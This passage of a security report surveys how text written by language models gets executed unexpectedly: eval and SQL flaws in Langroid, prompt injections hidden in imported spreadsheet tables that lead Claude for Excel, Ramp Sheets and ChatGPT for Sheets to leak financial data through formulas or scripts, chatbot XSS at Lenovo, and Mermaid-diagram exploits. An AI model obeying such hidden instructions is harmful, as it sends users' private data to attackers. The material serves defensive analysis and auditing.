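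OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) describes the same weakness in `TableChatAgent`. Langroid's maintainers addressed both in version 0.53.15, in May 2025, by sanitizing the input and adding warnings to the documentation. In February 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-25481* recorded a way around the table agent's filter. The bypass was caused by the value one checking function returned, and version 0.59.32 fixed it.

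Another flaw, CVE-2026-25879, involves database queries rather than table calculations. Langroid's `SQLChatAgent` ran SQL that the model had written. If the database account had powerful permissions, some of that SQL could read files or start programs on the database's machine. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25879*, the fix in version 0.63.0 allows only queries that read data and blocks a list of dangerous patterns. Developers can restore the old behavior by setting an option to allow dangerous operations. In July 2026, OSV's *GHSA-pmch-g965-grmr* (2026) reported that the list missed a family of functions that can read files from the server.

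Another flaw in the table calculations emerged the same month. OSV's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) explains that Langroid tried to restrict `eval` by giving it an empty set of local names. But Python supplies its built-in functions unless the developer replaces them in the global names, so the restriction had little effect. Vanna's short dictionary had created a similar false impression of safety. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, and the maintainers fixed it in version 0.65.2.

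Langroid's open labeling made its code execution easier to find but did not make its filters more reliable. For common calculations, the framework could avoid evaluating the model's formulas. The model would return the names of an operation and a column, such as "average" and "price", and a fixed program would do the arithmetic. Unusual questions that combine several columns or conditions would need more operations, or a sandbox to run the model's own formula.

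## Spreadsheet formulas, diagrams and HTML that run on the user's side

In the Python cases, the program that received the model's reply also ran it. Many products instead pass the reply to software the user has open, such as a spreadsheet, a web browser or a desktop chat program, and that software may interpret it too.

### Scripts, formulas and picture requests

Interpreting a model's text can have three quite different effects:

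| Effect | What the software does | Harmless example | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script execution | Runs general program code | A web page sorts a table when the user clicks a heading | Whatever the page, add-on or desktop program can reach |
| Formula evaluation | Computes an expression in the spreadsheet's own language | `=B2*C2` | Mostly other cells, though a few functions reach further |
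| Network request | Fetches a picture from a web address | A company logo in an email | The server at that address, which receives the address itself |

Only script execution is code execution in the full sense. A picture request runs no code, but it can still leak data through the web address. To show a picture from `https://example.com/logo.png?size=small`, the browser sends example.com the whole address, including `size=small`. If a model writes the address, it can replace `size=small` with a number from a private document, and the server's owner can read that number in an ordinary request log.

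Such leaks were common by mid-2025. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025), a software developer who collects these cases, described a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot as a variant of attacks on "a dozen different products".

### How text in a cell becomes a formula

When text entered into a cell starts with an equals sign, the spreadsheet treats it as a formula. For example, if the text is `=B2*C2`, the spreadsheet multiplies the two cells, displays the answer and updates it whenever either cell changes. The same normally happens when an AI add-in fills the cell. The user sees only the answer in the grid and has to select the cell to see the formula.

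Most formulas combine values from other cells and can do far less than Python. But some functions contact the internet. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, a guide from PromptArmor, a security company that monitors AI suppliers for its customers, lists several. `IMAGE` shows a picture from a web address, `IMPORTDATA` brings in data from one, and `HYPERLINK` makes a link, which sends nothing until someone clicks it. The address in any of these formulas can contain values from the workbook.

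### Claude for Excel and Ramp Sheets

*CellShock* describes how PromptArmor tested Claude for Excel in November 2025, when it was in a private trial. The testers created a financial model in Excel and pasted in a table of industry growth figures from an outside source. The table also contained instructions to Claude, in blue text on a blue background. The testers then asked Claude to summarize how their figures compared with the industry's and produce a visualization.

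Claude asked for permission to "Add visualization" and wrote an `IMAGE` formula into an empty cell, with a URL that contained a summary of the private figures. When Excel requested the image, PromptArmor's server logged revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins. No script ran. The formula had the same internet access as any other formula in the user's workbook, and Claude could read the confidential sheet because the user had it open.

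Claude accurately asked permission to change a cell, but the request didn't show the formula. Excel can warn users before a workbook contacts an outside service, but PromptArmor lists five situations in which it doesn't. One is when the user created the workbook on their own computer, as in this test. Excel's check therefore depended on where the file came from, but the hostile text had been copied and pasted in.

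In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the picture had loaded, treated it as an error and put an ordinary chart over it. The formula had already sent the data out, but the user was left with only the chart and no suspicious formula.

Anthropic's help page from October 2025, *Claude for Excel*, calls the product an "add-in", though it could build and change models as well as answer questions. Anthropic didn't sell it as an assistant or an agent. The company already warned there that hidden instructions could make Claude leak data through formulas, and told customers to use only trusted spreadsheets. It also listed functions that users could approve, but put `IMAGE` under "File system access" instead of "External data fetching", so a user checking which functions could send data out might have missed it.

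Anthropic responded by adding a warning for content that can contact the network. When PromptArmor retested on 24 November, the warning didn't always appear, and when it did, it didn't show invisible characters that could carry data in an address. The attack still worked with the older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the new default, Opus 4.5, was much more resistant. PromptArmor suspected that a language model controlled when the warning appeared. If so, a fixed check for the names of network functions would be more reliable, because hidden text in a table can't override it.

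PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* reports that by March 2026 the warning was red and showed the complete formula. Anthropic's later documentation, *Use Claude for Excel*, says users must confirm risky operations before they run. It still calls the product an add-in, but Anthropic now files the page under "office agents".

That PromptArmor report mainly concerns Ramp Sheets, a web spreadsheet from the finance software company Ramp. Ramp calls it an "AI spreadsheet editor" on its sales page and describes it as "powered by an AI agent" in its launch post. The trigger was almost the same. The user imported a table containing white text on a white background, then made an ordinary request to compare it with their own figures. Ramp's software inserted the `IMAGE` formula without asking for approval, which sent out the confidential figures with the request for the picture.

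PromptArmor reported the problem to Ramp on 19 February 2026. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March, blaming the delay on a change of reporting programs, and said on 16 March that it had resolved the issue. The exchange PromptArmor published includes no details of the fix.

PromptArmor, which sells protection against this kind of risk, slightly overstates it when its guide calls any cell with untrusted text "potentially executable". In both tests, the text did nothing until a model turned it into a formula, and the formula could send data but not run a program. The company is right that the usual protections against macros, which are small programs stored in a workbook, don't detect ordinary sentences. But administrators can still restrict what formulas do, and PromptArmor itself advises organizations to limit Excel's network features for all users.

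### A script in ChatGPT for Google Sheets

PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, published on 27 May 2026, describes an attack through OpenAI's add-on for Google Sheets. The attack again began when a user imported a sheet containing white text and asked for help with its data. This time, ChatGPT ran an external script rather than a formula, using the permissions the user had granted to the add-on.

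PromptArmor used scripts to do things that a formula that loads a picture can't. One script sent the user's financial model to PromptArmor's server, found a link to a budgeting workbook in it, and fetched that workbook too. It repeated the process until it had copied 12 workbooks. PromptArmor also used scripts to open a pop-up that could ask for passwords and to cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation.

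The testers had turned off "Apply edits automatically", so ChatGPT should have asked before changing anything, but the script ran anyway. Pressing "stop" in the sidebar didn't halt a script that had already started.

OpenAI did tell users that the product acts on their spreadsheets, so it would be unfair to treat the whole product as non-agentic. Its Google Workspace Marketplace entry says that ChatGPT "can take actions within your spreadsheet". Its help page, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, says that use counts towards a plan's "agentic usage limit", though it otherwise calls the product a "spreadsheet-native AI experience". But users couldn't tell from a promise to edit a spreadsheet that the model can run outside scripts. The help page also says that macros "may not be fully supported", which could leave readers thinking that the product runs less code than it does.

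The marketplace entry, last updated four days after PromptArmor's report, lists permission to manage spreadsheets "that this application has been installed in". A user could easily take that to mean one workbook.

PromptArmor waited 19 days before publishing, which isn't long to repair a product. It followed up twice in that time but received only an automated reply from OpenAI. With no fix announced, PromptArmor advised organizations to use OpenAI's workspace settings to control who could use the add-on.

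### Whose browser ran the script in Lenovo's chat?

A web page is written in HTML, which is text with tags that tell the browser how to treat it. For example, `<b>Total</b>` displays "Total" in bold. Other tags load pictures or run scripts in JavaScript, the browser's programming language. If a chat page inserts a model's reply as HTML, the browser treats any tags in the reply as part of the page. When an outsider's text runs as a script this way, security researchers call it cross-site scripting (XSS), a problem decades older than chatbots.

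Such a script has the same access to the site as the person who opens the page. After someone logs in, the site usually gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that proves the login. A script on the page can often read that cookie and send it elsewhere, and whoever receives it may be able to use the account without a password. An image loaded from another site can't read the site's cookies on its own.

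In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported this flaw in Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. Lenovo offered Lena to answer customers' questions, so it is a much clearer case of a non-agentic feature than the spreadsheet products. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot* says that a single 400-character message triggered the flaw. The message began with a normal question about a laptop, then asked for the answer in HTML and other formats. Lena's reply contained HTML that made the browser run a script.

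The script ran in both the customer's browser and the support agent's. According to the researchers' account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, it captured the customer's session cookies as soon as the conversation opened. The customer was the attacker, so these cookies gave them little they didn't already have. But Lena could transfer a conversation to a human, and the researchers said that when a support agent opened the conversation, the script captured the agent's cookies as well.

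The support agent's browser was the valuable one because its login gave access to the customer support platform. The agent didn't have to type a prompt or click a link. Lenovo's own staff read Lena's replies too, though its developers may have thought of them as something only customers read.

Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) reports that Lenovo has since taken steps to protect its systems. Cyber Security News attributes the flaw to weak checks on the chatbot's input and output, and to an insufficient content security policy (browser rules about what a page may load and run).

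INCIBE's *CVE-2025-51859* (2025) describes a flaw in Chaindesk, a service for building chatbots. An attacker could create a chatbot with standing instructions to include scripts in its replies. The scripts then ran in the browser of anyone who used the chatbot or opened a link to one of its conversations, and could steal that person's login.

Someone other than the user can also trigger a picture request by opening the reply. In PromptArmor's *OpenAI API logs unpatched data exfiltration*, an application blocked a reply containing a picture that would leak the user's data when loaded. A developer then opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, which rendered the reply's formatting and displayed the picture, so the data could still leave through the developer's browser.

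### How a diagram can carry a link or a script

Mermaid is a language for describing diagrams in text. The line `Order --> Invoice` describes two boxes with an arrow between them. When a model's reply includes a Mermaid block, the chat program passes the block to a drawing library. The library works out where the boxes go and usually produces SVG, a picture format that, like HTML, consists of tags. The program then places the SVG in the page.

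A fixed program draws a Mermaid diagram from a declarative specification, which should be safe if the program treats the whole specification strictly as data. Otherwise the diagram can carry active content, because the specification can include links and styling, and the text of its labels ends up in the page.

Security researcher Adam Logue used a diagram to leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant for Microsoft's office software. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, the attack began with a request to summarize an Excel file that contained instructions in white text. Copilot used the user's own access to look up their recent emails. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot arbitrary data exfiltration via Mermaid diagrams*, it then drew a diagram that looked like a login button, with the email text encoded in the button's link.

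No script ran, and nothing left the user's account until they clicked. The click made the browser open an address on Logue's server that contained the emails. A user who believed the document required a login had a good reason to click. Microsoft removed the ability to interact with such content in diagrams, and had fixed the problem by September 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber. Logue compared his finding with an earlier Mermaid leak in the code editor Cursor, which worked by loading outside images and so needed no click.

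### DeepChat and the desktop

A browser isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. A script on a malicious page may steal a login for that site, but normally it can't open the user's files or start a program. Desktop programs built on web technology can weaken this separation. Many use Electron, a framework that displays the program's windows as web pages. These pages exchange messages with a privileged process that can access files and start other programs.

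DeepChat is an open-source desktop program, built on Electron, for chatting with models from several companies. *DeepChat AI agent XSS-to-RCE via Mermaid and Electron IPC* (Stefani, 2025) describes how, in December 2025, a specially written diagram could make it run system commands. The diagram made the page run JavaScript, and DeepChat let any script in the page send messages to its privileged process. The script could therefore use that process to run commands with the same access to the computer as DeepChat itself, including stored conversations, local files and the user's API keys for paid models.

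The trigger was simply displaying the diagram, which could come from the user, a document, an outside tool or the model. DeepChat's developers needed several attempts to fix it:

| Published | Identifier | Affected versions | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-58768 | Before 0.3.5 | The program inserted diagram content directly into the page |
| 3 December 2025 | CVE-2025-66222 | 0.5.0 and earlier | A script in a diagram could register and start a harmful tool server |
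| 9 December 2025 | CVE-2025-66481 | 0.5.1 and earlier | The new filter missed some ways of writing HTML |
| 16 December 2025 | CVE-2025-67744 | Before 0.5.3 | Unsafe Mermaid settings and an exposed message channel |

OSV's *DeepChat's Mermaid rendering has XSS leading to RCE* attributes even the September flaw to an incomplete fix for an earlier script problem. The filter in the third row searched the diagram for dangerous patterns, but according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66481* (2025), an attacker could get around it by writing the same HTML differently. PandasAI's filters for Python had failed in much the same way.

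All four entries mention the route from the page to the operating system. Closing it would have limited the damage from every faulty diagram filter, including undiscovered ones. MITRE's *Mermaid XSS vulnerability leads to Remote Code Execution* (2025) attributes the last flaw to both the exposed channel and the Mermaid settings, and lists version 0.5.3 as the fix.

The official descriptions differ on what kind of product DeepChat is. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66222* (2025) describes it as a "smart assistant", the entry six days later as an "AI chat platform", and MITRE's entry the week after that as an "agent platform". The label makes little difference here, since a user of any of the three would expect a diagram to be a picture.

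Another repair followed in February 2026, this time for HTML in ordinary replies. SecureLayer7's *DeepChat openExternal RCE via XSS in Electron* describes a function that passed links to the operating system to open. A web address opens in the browser, but DeepChat accepted every type of address, and on a Mac an address that points to a local program can start that program. A script in a model's reply could call the function with the user's privileges.

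The developers restricted it to five types of address, such as web and email links. This blocked the most dangerous thing that scripts in replies could do, but the scripts could still run, so SecureLayer7, a security testing company, considers the change a partial fix.

### Escaping, content security policies and isolated frames

Escaping makes a browser display characters that it would otherwise interpret. Before putting text in a page, the program replaces each `<` with the code `&lt;`. The browser then shows `<b>Total</b>` exactly as written, and a script tag would also appear as harmless text. This is very strong protection for chat answers that need only plain text, as most of Lena's answers to laptop questions would.

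Most chat developers also want headings, tables and links, which escaping everything would remove. They can permit a short list of tags and delete the rest, using a well-tested library rather than their own text patterns. For DeepChat, SecureLayer7 suggests permitting paragraphs, lists, pictures and a few similar tags while removing anything that runs code. For Mermaid, Stefani recommends turning off interactive features unless the product needs them, and acknowledges that users would lose some functions.

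Spreadsheets have a simple form of escaping too. A program can store the model's output as text even if it begins with an equals sign. That works for an add-in that only summarizes or labels rows. An add-in that writes formulas needs a list of permitted functions instead. The list could allow `SUM` and `AVERAGE` but require approval for `IMAGE`.

A content security policy (CSP) still helps if a harmful tag gets through. It is a list of rules that the site sends with the page and the browser enforces, whatever the model writes. One rule can block scripts written directly into the page, and another can allow images only from the site's own server.

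SecureLayer7's sample policy for DeepChat would have stopped that attack by blocking scripts in a reply. But it allows pictures from any encrypted web address, so a model could still leak data through a picture. A product that doesn't need outside pictures can close this gap by blocking them.

Trusting a few well-known sites is also risky. In January 2026, Willison described a leak in Superhuman AI, an email product. When asked to summarize recent mail, the model followed instructions in one email and sent the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's Google Form. The product's policy allowed images from docs.google.com, and a form on that site can record data from the URL of an image request. No script ran, and the model used its existing access to the user's inbox. Superhuman fixed the problem.

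A 2026 leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot used Bing in a similar way. As the Cloud Security Alliance explains, the victim clicked a link that opened Copilot's search with the attacker's instructions already in it. Copilot found an email and put its title in a picture address on bing.com, which the policy allowed. The browser contacted only Bing, but Bing's servers then fetched a picture from the attacker's site and passed the title along. Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, according to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. A developer who adds a site to a policy therefore has to check whether that site stores or forwards what it receives.

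Some features, such as a preview of a web page the model has written, have to show working HTML. They can show it in an isolated frame, which is a separate page inside the main one. At the browser's strictest sandbox setting, the frame can't run scripts, and the browser treats it as a different site, so it can't read the main page's cookies. A developer can allow scripts for an interactive chart while keeping the frame separate. If Lenovo had shown Lena's replies this way, a script might still have run in the support agent's browser, but it couldn't have read the agent's cookies.

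A frame can still load external images unless a content security policy forbids it, so a preview needs both the frame and the policy. In a desktop program, the developer must also keep the privileged message channel out of the frame. Stefani recommends giving pages only a few narrow functions instead of the whole channel, and DeepChat's link opener shows why each of those functions must check its input.

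## What the cases share and why the paths were missed

In each documented case, a program interpreted text that a model had written, and the interpreter could do more than the user's request needed. The table compares eleven of these cases. The sink's depth is how far it lay from the function or button that the person used.

| Feature | What the user asked for | What ran | Where | On by default? | How deep the sink lay | What the maintainer did |
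|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanna.AI 0.x charts | An answer from a database | Python chart code | Application's server | Yes | In a helper function behind `ask` | Wrote a hardening guide, later redesigned the product |
| PandasAI | An answer about a table | Python data code | Developer's program | Yes | Inside the library, behind a filter | Added filters and an optional sandbox, then dropped the filters |
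| LangChain `LLMMathChain` | A calculation | Python, later a formula | Developer's program | Yes, in this chain | At first in the chain, later in numexpr | Replaced `exec` with numexpr, later deprecated the chain |
| LlamaIndex Evaporate | Facts from documents | A Python function | Developer's program | Yes, in this feature | Inside the library | Exempted the feature from CVEs |
| vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser | Help that needed a tool | A Python expression | Model server | No | Last fallback in a type converter | Removed `eval` |
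| verl's grader | A score for a math answer | A Python expression | Training machine | For matrix answers | One branch of a comparison function | Did not respond |
| Langflow's assistant | A new component | The component's Python code | Langflow server | Yes, in the assistant | Third function in the validation route | Stopped running code during validation |
| Langroid's document chat | A figure from documents | A pandas expression | Developer's program | Yes, in this component | One field of a query plan | Added a filter and warnings |
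| Claude for Excel | A comparison and a chart | A spreadsheet formula | User's workbook | After the user approved the edit | Not public | Added warnings that show the formula |
| Lenovo's Lena | Help with a laptop | JavaScript | Browsers of the customer and the support agent | Yes | Not public | Took steps to protect its systems |
| DeepChat | A diagram | JavaScript, then system commands | User's computer | Yes | Behind a drawing library and a message channel | Repaired the diagram code several times |

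Vanna, PandasAI and Evaporate ran generated code by design, because the code produced the answer. vLLM only had to read a value, verl to compare two matrices, and Langflow to check some code before showing it, and none of these tasks required running code.

This difference largely explains the last column. vLLM and Langflow removed the execution, and their users lost very little. Vanna's and PandasAI's maintainers would have had to give up or rebuild a popular feature, so they turned to guidance and filters. verl doesn't fit the pattern, since its makers could have replaced their call fairly easily but never answered the report.

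The default settings differ less than they appear to in the table. vLLM is the only clear "no", because operators had to opt in. In most other rows, the code ran as soon as a developer chose to use the feature. Vanna is the exception, because a developer who only wanted SQL also got generated charts.

### How common these flaws are

Ma and colleagues counted such flaws, which they call "LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities", across open-source AI software. They started by searching three public databases for vulnerabilities in the 230 components listed on Huntr, the platform through which Tong Liu reported the Vanna flaw. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 vulnerabilities.

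Five security researchers then labeled the records independently, reconstructing how each attack worked. They did this by hand because vulnerability records seldom show whether an attack needs a model. They set aside 2,772 as unrelated to language models. Another 75 affected language-model software but needed no model to exploit. For example, a library may run hidden code while loading a malicious model file, before the model has written a word. The remaining 41 needed a model's participation. Ma and colleagues call the collection of 116 LiLCVE, and they divide the 41 into five categories:

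| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A program runs generated code or expressions | 20 | LangChain's math chain |
| A program runs generated database queries | 7 | A SQL feature in LlamaIndex |
| The model chooses a tool or fills in its arguments | 7 | mcp-markdownify-server |
| A program displays the model's output unsafely | 4 | The chat program ChuanhuChatGPT |
| A program parses or dispatches the model's output unsafely | 3 | vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser |

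Generated code accounts for almost half of the 41 cases. The real share is slightly higher, because vLLM's flaw counts here as a parsing problem even though the parser ran the model's text as Python.

Forty-one out of 2,888 is only 1.4%. An older collection that Ma and colleagues checked had an even smaller share, 11 out of 1,229 (0.9%). But these are shares of published vulnerabilities, and the researchers left out doubtful cases. The newer dataset also stops at 2025 and covers only open-source components, so it omits the 2026 flaws in verl and Langflow, as well as closed products such as Lena.

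Assessors had rated 21 of the 41 as critical, or 51.2%. The paper's abstract and main text give different figures for how far this exceeds the share for other flaws, so the count is safer to use than the comparison. But the count depends on who does the scoring. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024) gives that Vanna identifier a score of 9.8, which is critical, while the other identifier for the same call to `exec` has a score of 8.1, which is high. In a set of 41, changing one rating to or from critical moves the share by more than two percentage points.

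In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a larger share. Of the 529 vulnerabilities they examined in 77 open-source projects, 24 (4.5%) came from software that used a model's output without validating it. Eleven of the 24 led to code or command injection and five to SQL injection. The rest let an attacker manipulate files, run scripts in a web page or make a server send network requests.

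The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Huntr's list includes general computing frameworks, which add many vulnerabilities unrelated to language models. Wang and colleagues kept only projects for building or running such models. The mix of flaws is much the same, though. Code or command injection makes up 11 of the 24, and generated code 20 of the 41. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies relied on Huntr and probably counted some of the same flaws.

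Wang and colleagues also scanned the internet and found that 45.6% of the 63,243 language-model services they reached had at least one remotely exploitable vulnerability. That figure covers every kind of flaw, so it isn't an estimate of how common hidden execution paths are.

Errors in vulnerability databases make these flaws harder to count. Shen, Dai and colleagues noted in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* that the entry for PandasAI's synthetic-data flaw classed it as missing authorization, when it was code injection. They also searched project discussions on GitHub, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an entry for it.

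### What happened when AI tools tried to repair them

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI tools could fix the flaws. They paired five repair tools, which use a model to find and edit the faulty code, with four models, and gave each of the 20 combinations a description of the vulnerability. A repair counted only if the program still built, blocked every attack in the tests and kept its normal functions.

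On average, the tools repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws they attempted and about 36.6% of the flaws that needed no model. They did better on flaws involving generated code, where the best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 15 of 20. Ma and colleagues attribute this to calls such as `exec` being easy to locate. Unsafe display of a model's output was the hardest category, and 15 of the 20 combinations repaired none of these flaws. But no combination attempted more than four, so a score of zero is less striking than it sounds.

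The 20 combinations failed 571 times, and 469 of those attempts produced a patch. Of these patches, 339 (72.3%) passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. Most of the 339 (219) kept the program working but left it open to attack. The other 120 stopped the attack but broke something that users needed.

One of these failures involved LlamaIndex, which ran SQL that a model had written. One SQL command could create files on the server, so the repair tool searched queries for dangerous words and ended up rejecting harmless ones that used a name such as "attach". LlamaIndex's own developers had instead configured the database to refuse the dangerous action. PandasAI's human maintainers had the same problem with "osmosis", so the mistake isn't unique to AI tools.

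In ChuanhuChatGPT, the repair tool made HTML harmless on the usual route to the screen, but some messages bypassed that route. The developers' repair cleaned every message at the point of display, whichever route it had taken.

The 10.8-point gap may reflect the size of the repairs rather than a model's involvement. The developers' own patches changed a median of 43 lines for LLM-in-the-loop flaws, against 14 for the others. Without adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were a little over half as high for LLM-in-the-loop flaws (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). When Ma and colleagues adjusted for several factors at once, including programming language, severity and year, the ratio rose to 0.78, for which they give no interval. The models they tested are no longer the newest, so success rates are probably higher today.

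The tests used prepared malicious outputs instead of a live model. They measured whether the repaired program could handle such outputs safely, but not how easily an attacker could get a model to write them.

### Reassuring names and convenient defaults

Public accounts of these cases rarely include the developers' reasons for writing or approving the calls, so explanations of the oversight are mostly inferences from the code, documentation and studies of other software.

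The names `get_plotly_figure`, `math_equal` and `validate_component_code` suggest that these functions only fetch, compare or check something, so a reviewer who decides what to read by name could easily skip them. The order of discovery fits this explanation. LangChain's math chain and PandasAI were openly described as running Python, and outsiders reported code execution in both in early 2023. The report on verl's grader came in 2026.

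But the products differ in age and popularity, which also affects when someone finds a flaw. vLLM's flaw became public within about two months of its introduction, even though the parser's job sounds harmless.

Default settings help explain why so many people were exposed, but they are a weaker explanation for why nobody noticed. For example, anyone who read the code of Vanna's `ask` could see the `visualize` option. Wang and colleagues also warn that many frameworks for running language models are "designed for local experimentation", though their main concern is missing access controls.

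vLLM is a useful counterexample. Its path was off by default, which must have reduced the number of exposed servers, but the flaw still got into two releases. An optional feature may even receive less scrutiny, because fewer people use it and have a reason to read its code. No study of these cases has tested that.

### Attention to the familiar risk

JFrog's researchers expected SQL injection in Vanna and were surprised to find code execution through its charts. This is direct evidence that an obvious risk can draw attention first, but it comes from one team, and that team still found the chart problem.

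In an experiment for *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most with several years of professional programming experience, to review a change to a Java program that managed employees' vacations. The researchers didn't mention security. One group reviewed code with a SQL injection flaw, while the other reviewed code that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one.

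Both flaws came from unchecked input, and participants could find either one from the code on the screen. But 52 of 80 people found the SQL injection, while only 14 of 66 found the unchecked number. Those who spotted the SQL flaw often explained that it was common and easy to notice. One participant considered injection "whenever I see an SQL statement".

The experiment supports the idea that reviewers find the attacks they already know. It doesn't show that a familiar risk distracts them from an unfamiliar one, because no participant reviewed code containing both flaws. Braz and colleagues had also planted an ordinary bug, and eight people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken that bug for the vulnerability. But finding the bug had no statistically significant effect on whether participants found the vulnerability, so the evidence for distraction is weak.

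Applying the result to language models requires a further inference. Experienced Python programmers know that `exec` is dangerous, so in that respect it resembles SQL injection more than the unchecked number. The source of the text is probably the unfamiliar part. Programmers who would never run code from a stranger may not realize that a model's reply can come partly from one.

### Calls buried in other code

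*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 code reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system project. Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws they could recognize from a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function, than flaws that required running the code or understanding a larger part of the program. They were also more likely to miss a flaw when the change was spread over many directories.

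These findings partly weaken the explanation that the paths were missed because they were hidden. Reviewers usually catch a plain call to `exec` or `eval`. A scanner flagged PandasAI's call, and an automated reviewer reportedly flagged vLLM's, so in those cases someone still had to decide that the finding mattered.

To make that decision, a reviewer has to understand how an outsider can influence the text, which takes much more context. In Vanna, the text passed from the user's question through two prompts and two model replies before it reached `exec`. A reviewer can't work out what a model's reply might contain by reading the code, as they could for a function. Applying the Chromium OS results here is an inference, because the study covers reviews from 2011 to 2019 and doesn't include language models.

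More experienced reviewers don't seem to be an easy solution. Paul and colleagues were surprised to find that people with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a vulnerability. Experienced reviewers may get harder changes or have more reviews to finish.

LangChain's developers replaced `exec` with a library that itself called `eval`, so an evaluator hidden in a dependency clearly mattered there. In most of the cases, though, the call that ran the code was in the product's own source, so a hidden dependency can't explain why its developers missed it. It better explains why companies that build on these libraries would miss the path, since none of it is in their own code.

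The repair experiment also suggests that these calls aren't especially hard to see once someone points out the problem. Given a description of the flaw, the AI tools did better on generated code than on most other categories.

### Trust in the model's output

The CERT Coordination Center describes the code that PandasAI generated as "implicitly trusted". Wang and colleagues blame systems that treat a model's output as inherently trustworthy. Both describe how the software handled the output, which doesn't establish what its developers believed.

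Some developers plainly didn't trust the model. PandasAI's maintainers filtered its code but trusted their filters too much, and LlamaIndex's developers acknowledged Evaporate's security holes but relied on users to be careful. Trust in the model better explains vLLM and verl, which passed its text to `eval` unfiltered.

Research on programmers who use AI assistants offers some indirect support. Thirteen of the early adopters interviewed for *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025) considered model-written code secure enough for their purposes, mainly because they weren't using it in production or for anything critical. Eight participants stressed that developers are responsible for checking it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) cites earlier research to argue that developers can trust such code without good reason and often struggle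 to spot security problems.

These studies concern code that a programmer receives, can read and can reject. On a hidden execution path, the code runs before anyone can read it, so the user's skill makes no difference. The interviews are still relevant to the feature's developer. The argument "It isn't in production" resembles the Vanna maintainer's defense of settings meant for a quick trial.

### Warnings that came too late or in the wrong place

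Most of the warnings were in places where only some developers would look, such as Vanna's separate guide or LlamaIndex's source code. But placement can't fully explain why the paths were missed, because a LangChain developer passed model-generated text to `sympify` despite the prominent warning in SymPy's documentation.

Braz and colleagues also tested the effect of a warning in their experiment. After the first review, they told every participant that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only 7 did. After the warning, 60 of the 146 participants still had not found the flaw.

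Many of those who succeeded on the second try said they had needed a reminder to think about security, so a general warning can help people who already know what to look for. For an unfamiliar flaw, the warning probably has to be specific, such as "this option runs Python written by the model on your server". This is an inference, because the experiment didn't compare different wordings.

### Documented execution as intended behavior

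Some maintainers would dispute that these paths were missed. Vizro-AI, which creates charts with code from a language model, has a documentation page about its use of `exec`. Its maintainers list nine permitted packages there, including pandas and Plotly, and restrict methods that read or write data files. They warn that such safeguards "can never be 100% effective" and tell users to run the code in isolation and admit only trusted people. They add that users remain responsible for safety.

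This is a reasonable position for a tool whose purpose is to turn generated code into charts. Only the person who installs it knows whether it will run on a private laptop or a public server. Treating every documented interpreter as a vulnerability would also fill security alerts with features that work as designed. LlamaIndex's policy of refusing CVEs for its experimental and openly risky features has a similar justification.

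But this position depends on advice that users can follow correctly. Vizro's page lists a "virtual environment" as a way to isolate the code, alongside virtual machines and containers. In Python, that term normally means a separate set of installed packages. It doesn't stop a program from reading the user's files, so a developer who chose this option could have no real protection.

The argument also covers only code execution that the maintainers intended and disclosed. It is a fair defense of Vizro-AI and, to some extent, of Vanna and PandasAI, but not of vLLM's type converter or verl's grader, because those functions were not meant to run code.

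Shen and colleagues classify how developers respond to vulnerabilities. They count a security notice or a move to an experimental package as mitigation, but have a separate category for flaws that attackers can still exploit if the user configures the software badly. Vanna's guide seems to belong in the second category, because its protection depends on each developer making the recommended changes.

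Openly calling a product an agent doesn't make its code safer either. Shen and colleagues examined 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular agent applications. Code injection was the most common type, with 48 cases and an average score of 9.24 out of 10. They traced 52 of the 221 to tools that received a model's output without proper filtering, so developers who deliberately gave a model tools often made the same mistake as those who put an interpreter behind a chart option. The sample contains only agents, so it can't show whether they are more or less secure than non-agentic features.

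## How to audit a library for these paths

An audit for hidden execution paths starts from the calls to the model, because a feature like Vanna's chart option does not appear in any list of tools. The auditor lists every feature that calls a model, follows each reply to its last use, searches for sinks in the library and its dependencies, and reads the default settings. The auditor then runs the feature to confirm what happens. Researchers have automated several of these steps since 2023, though each of their tools misses some known flaws.

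### From the model call to the last use of the reply

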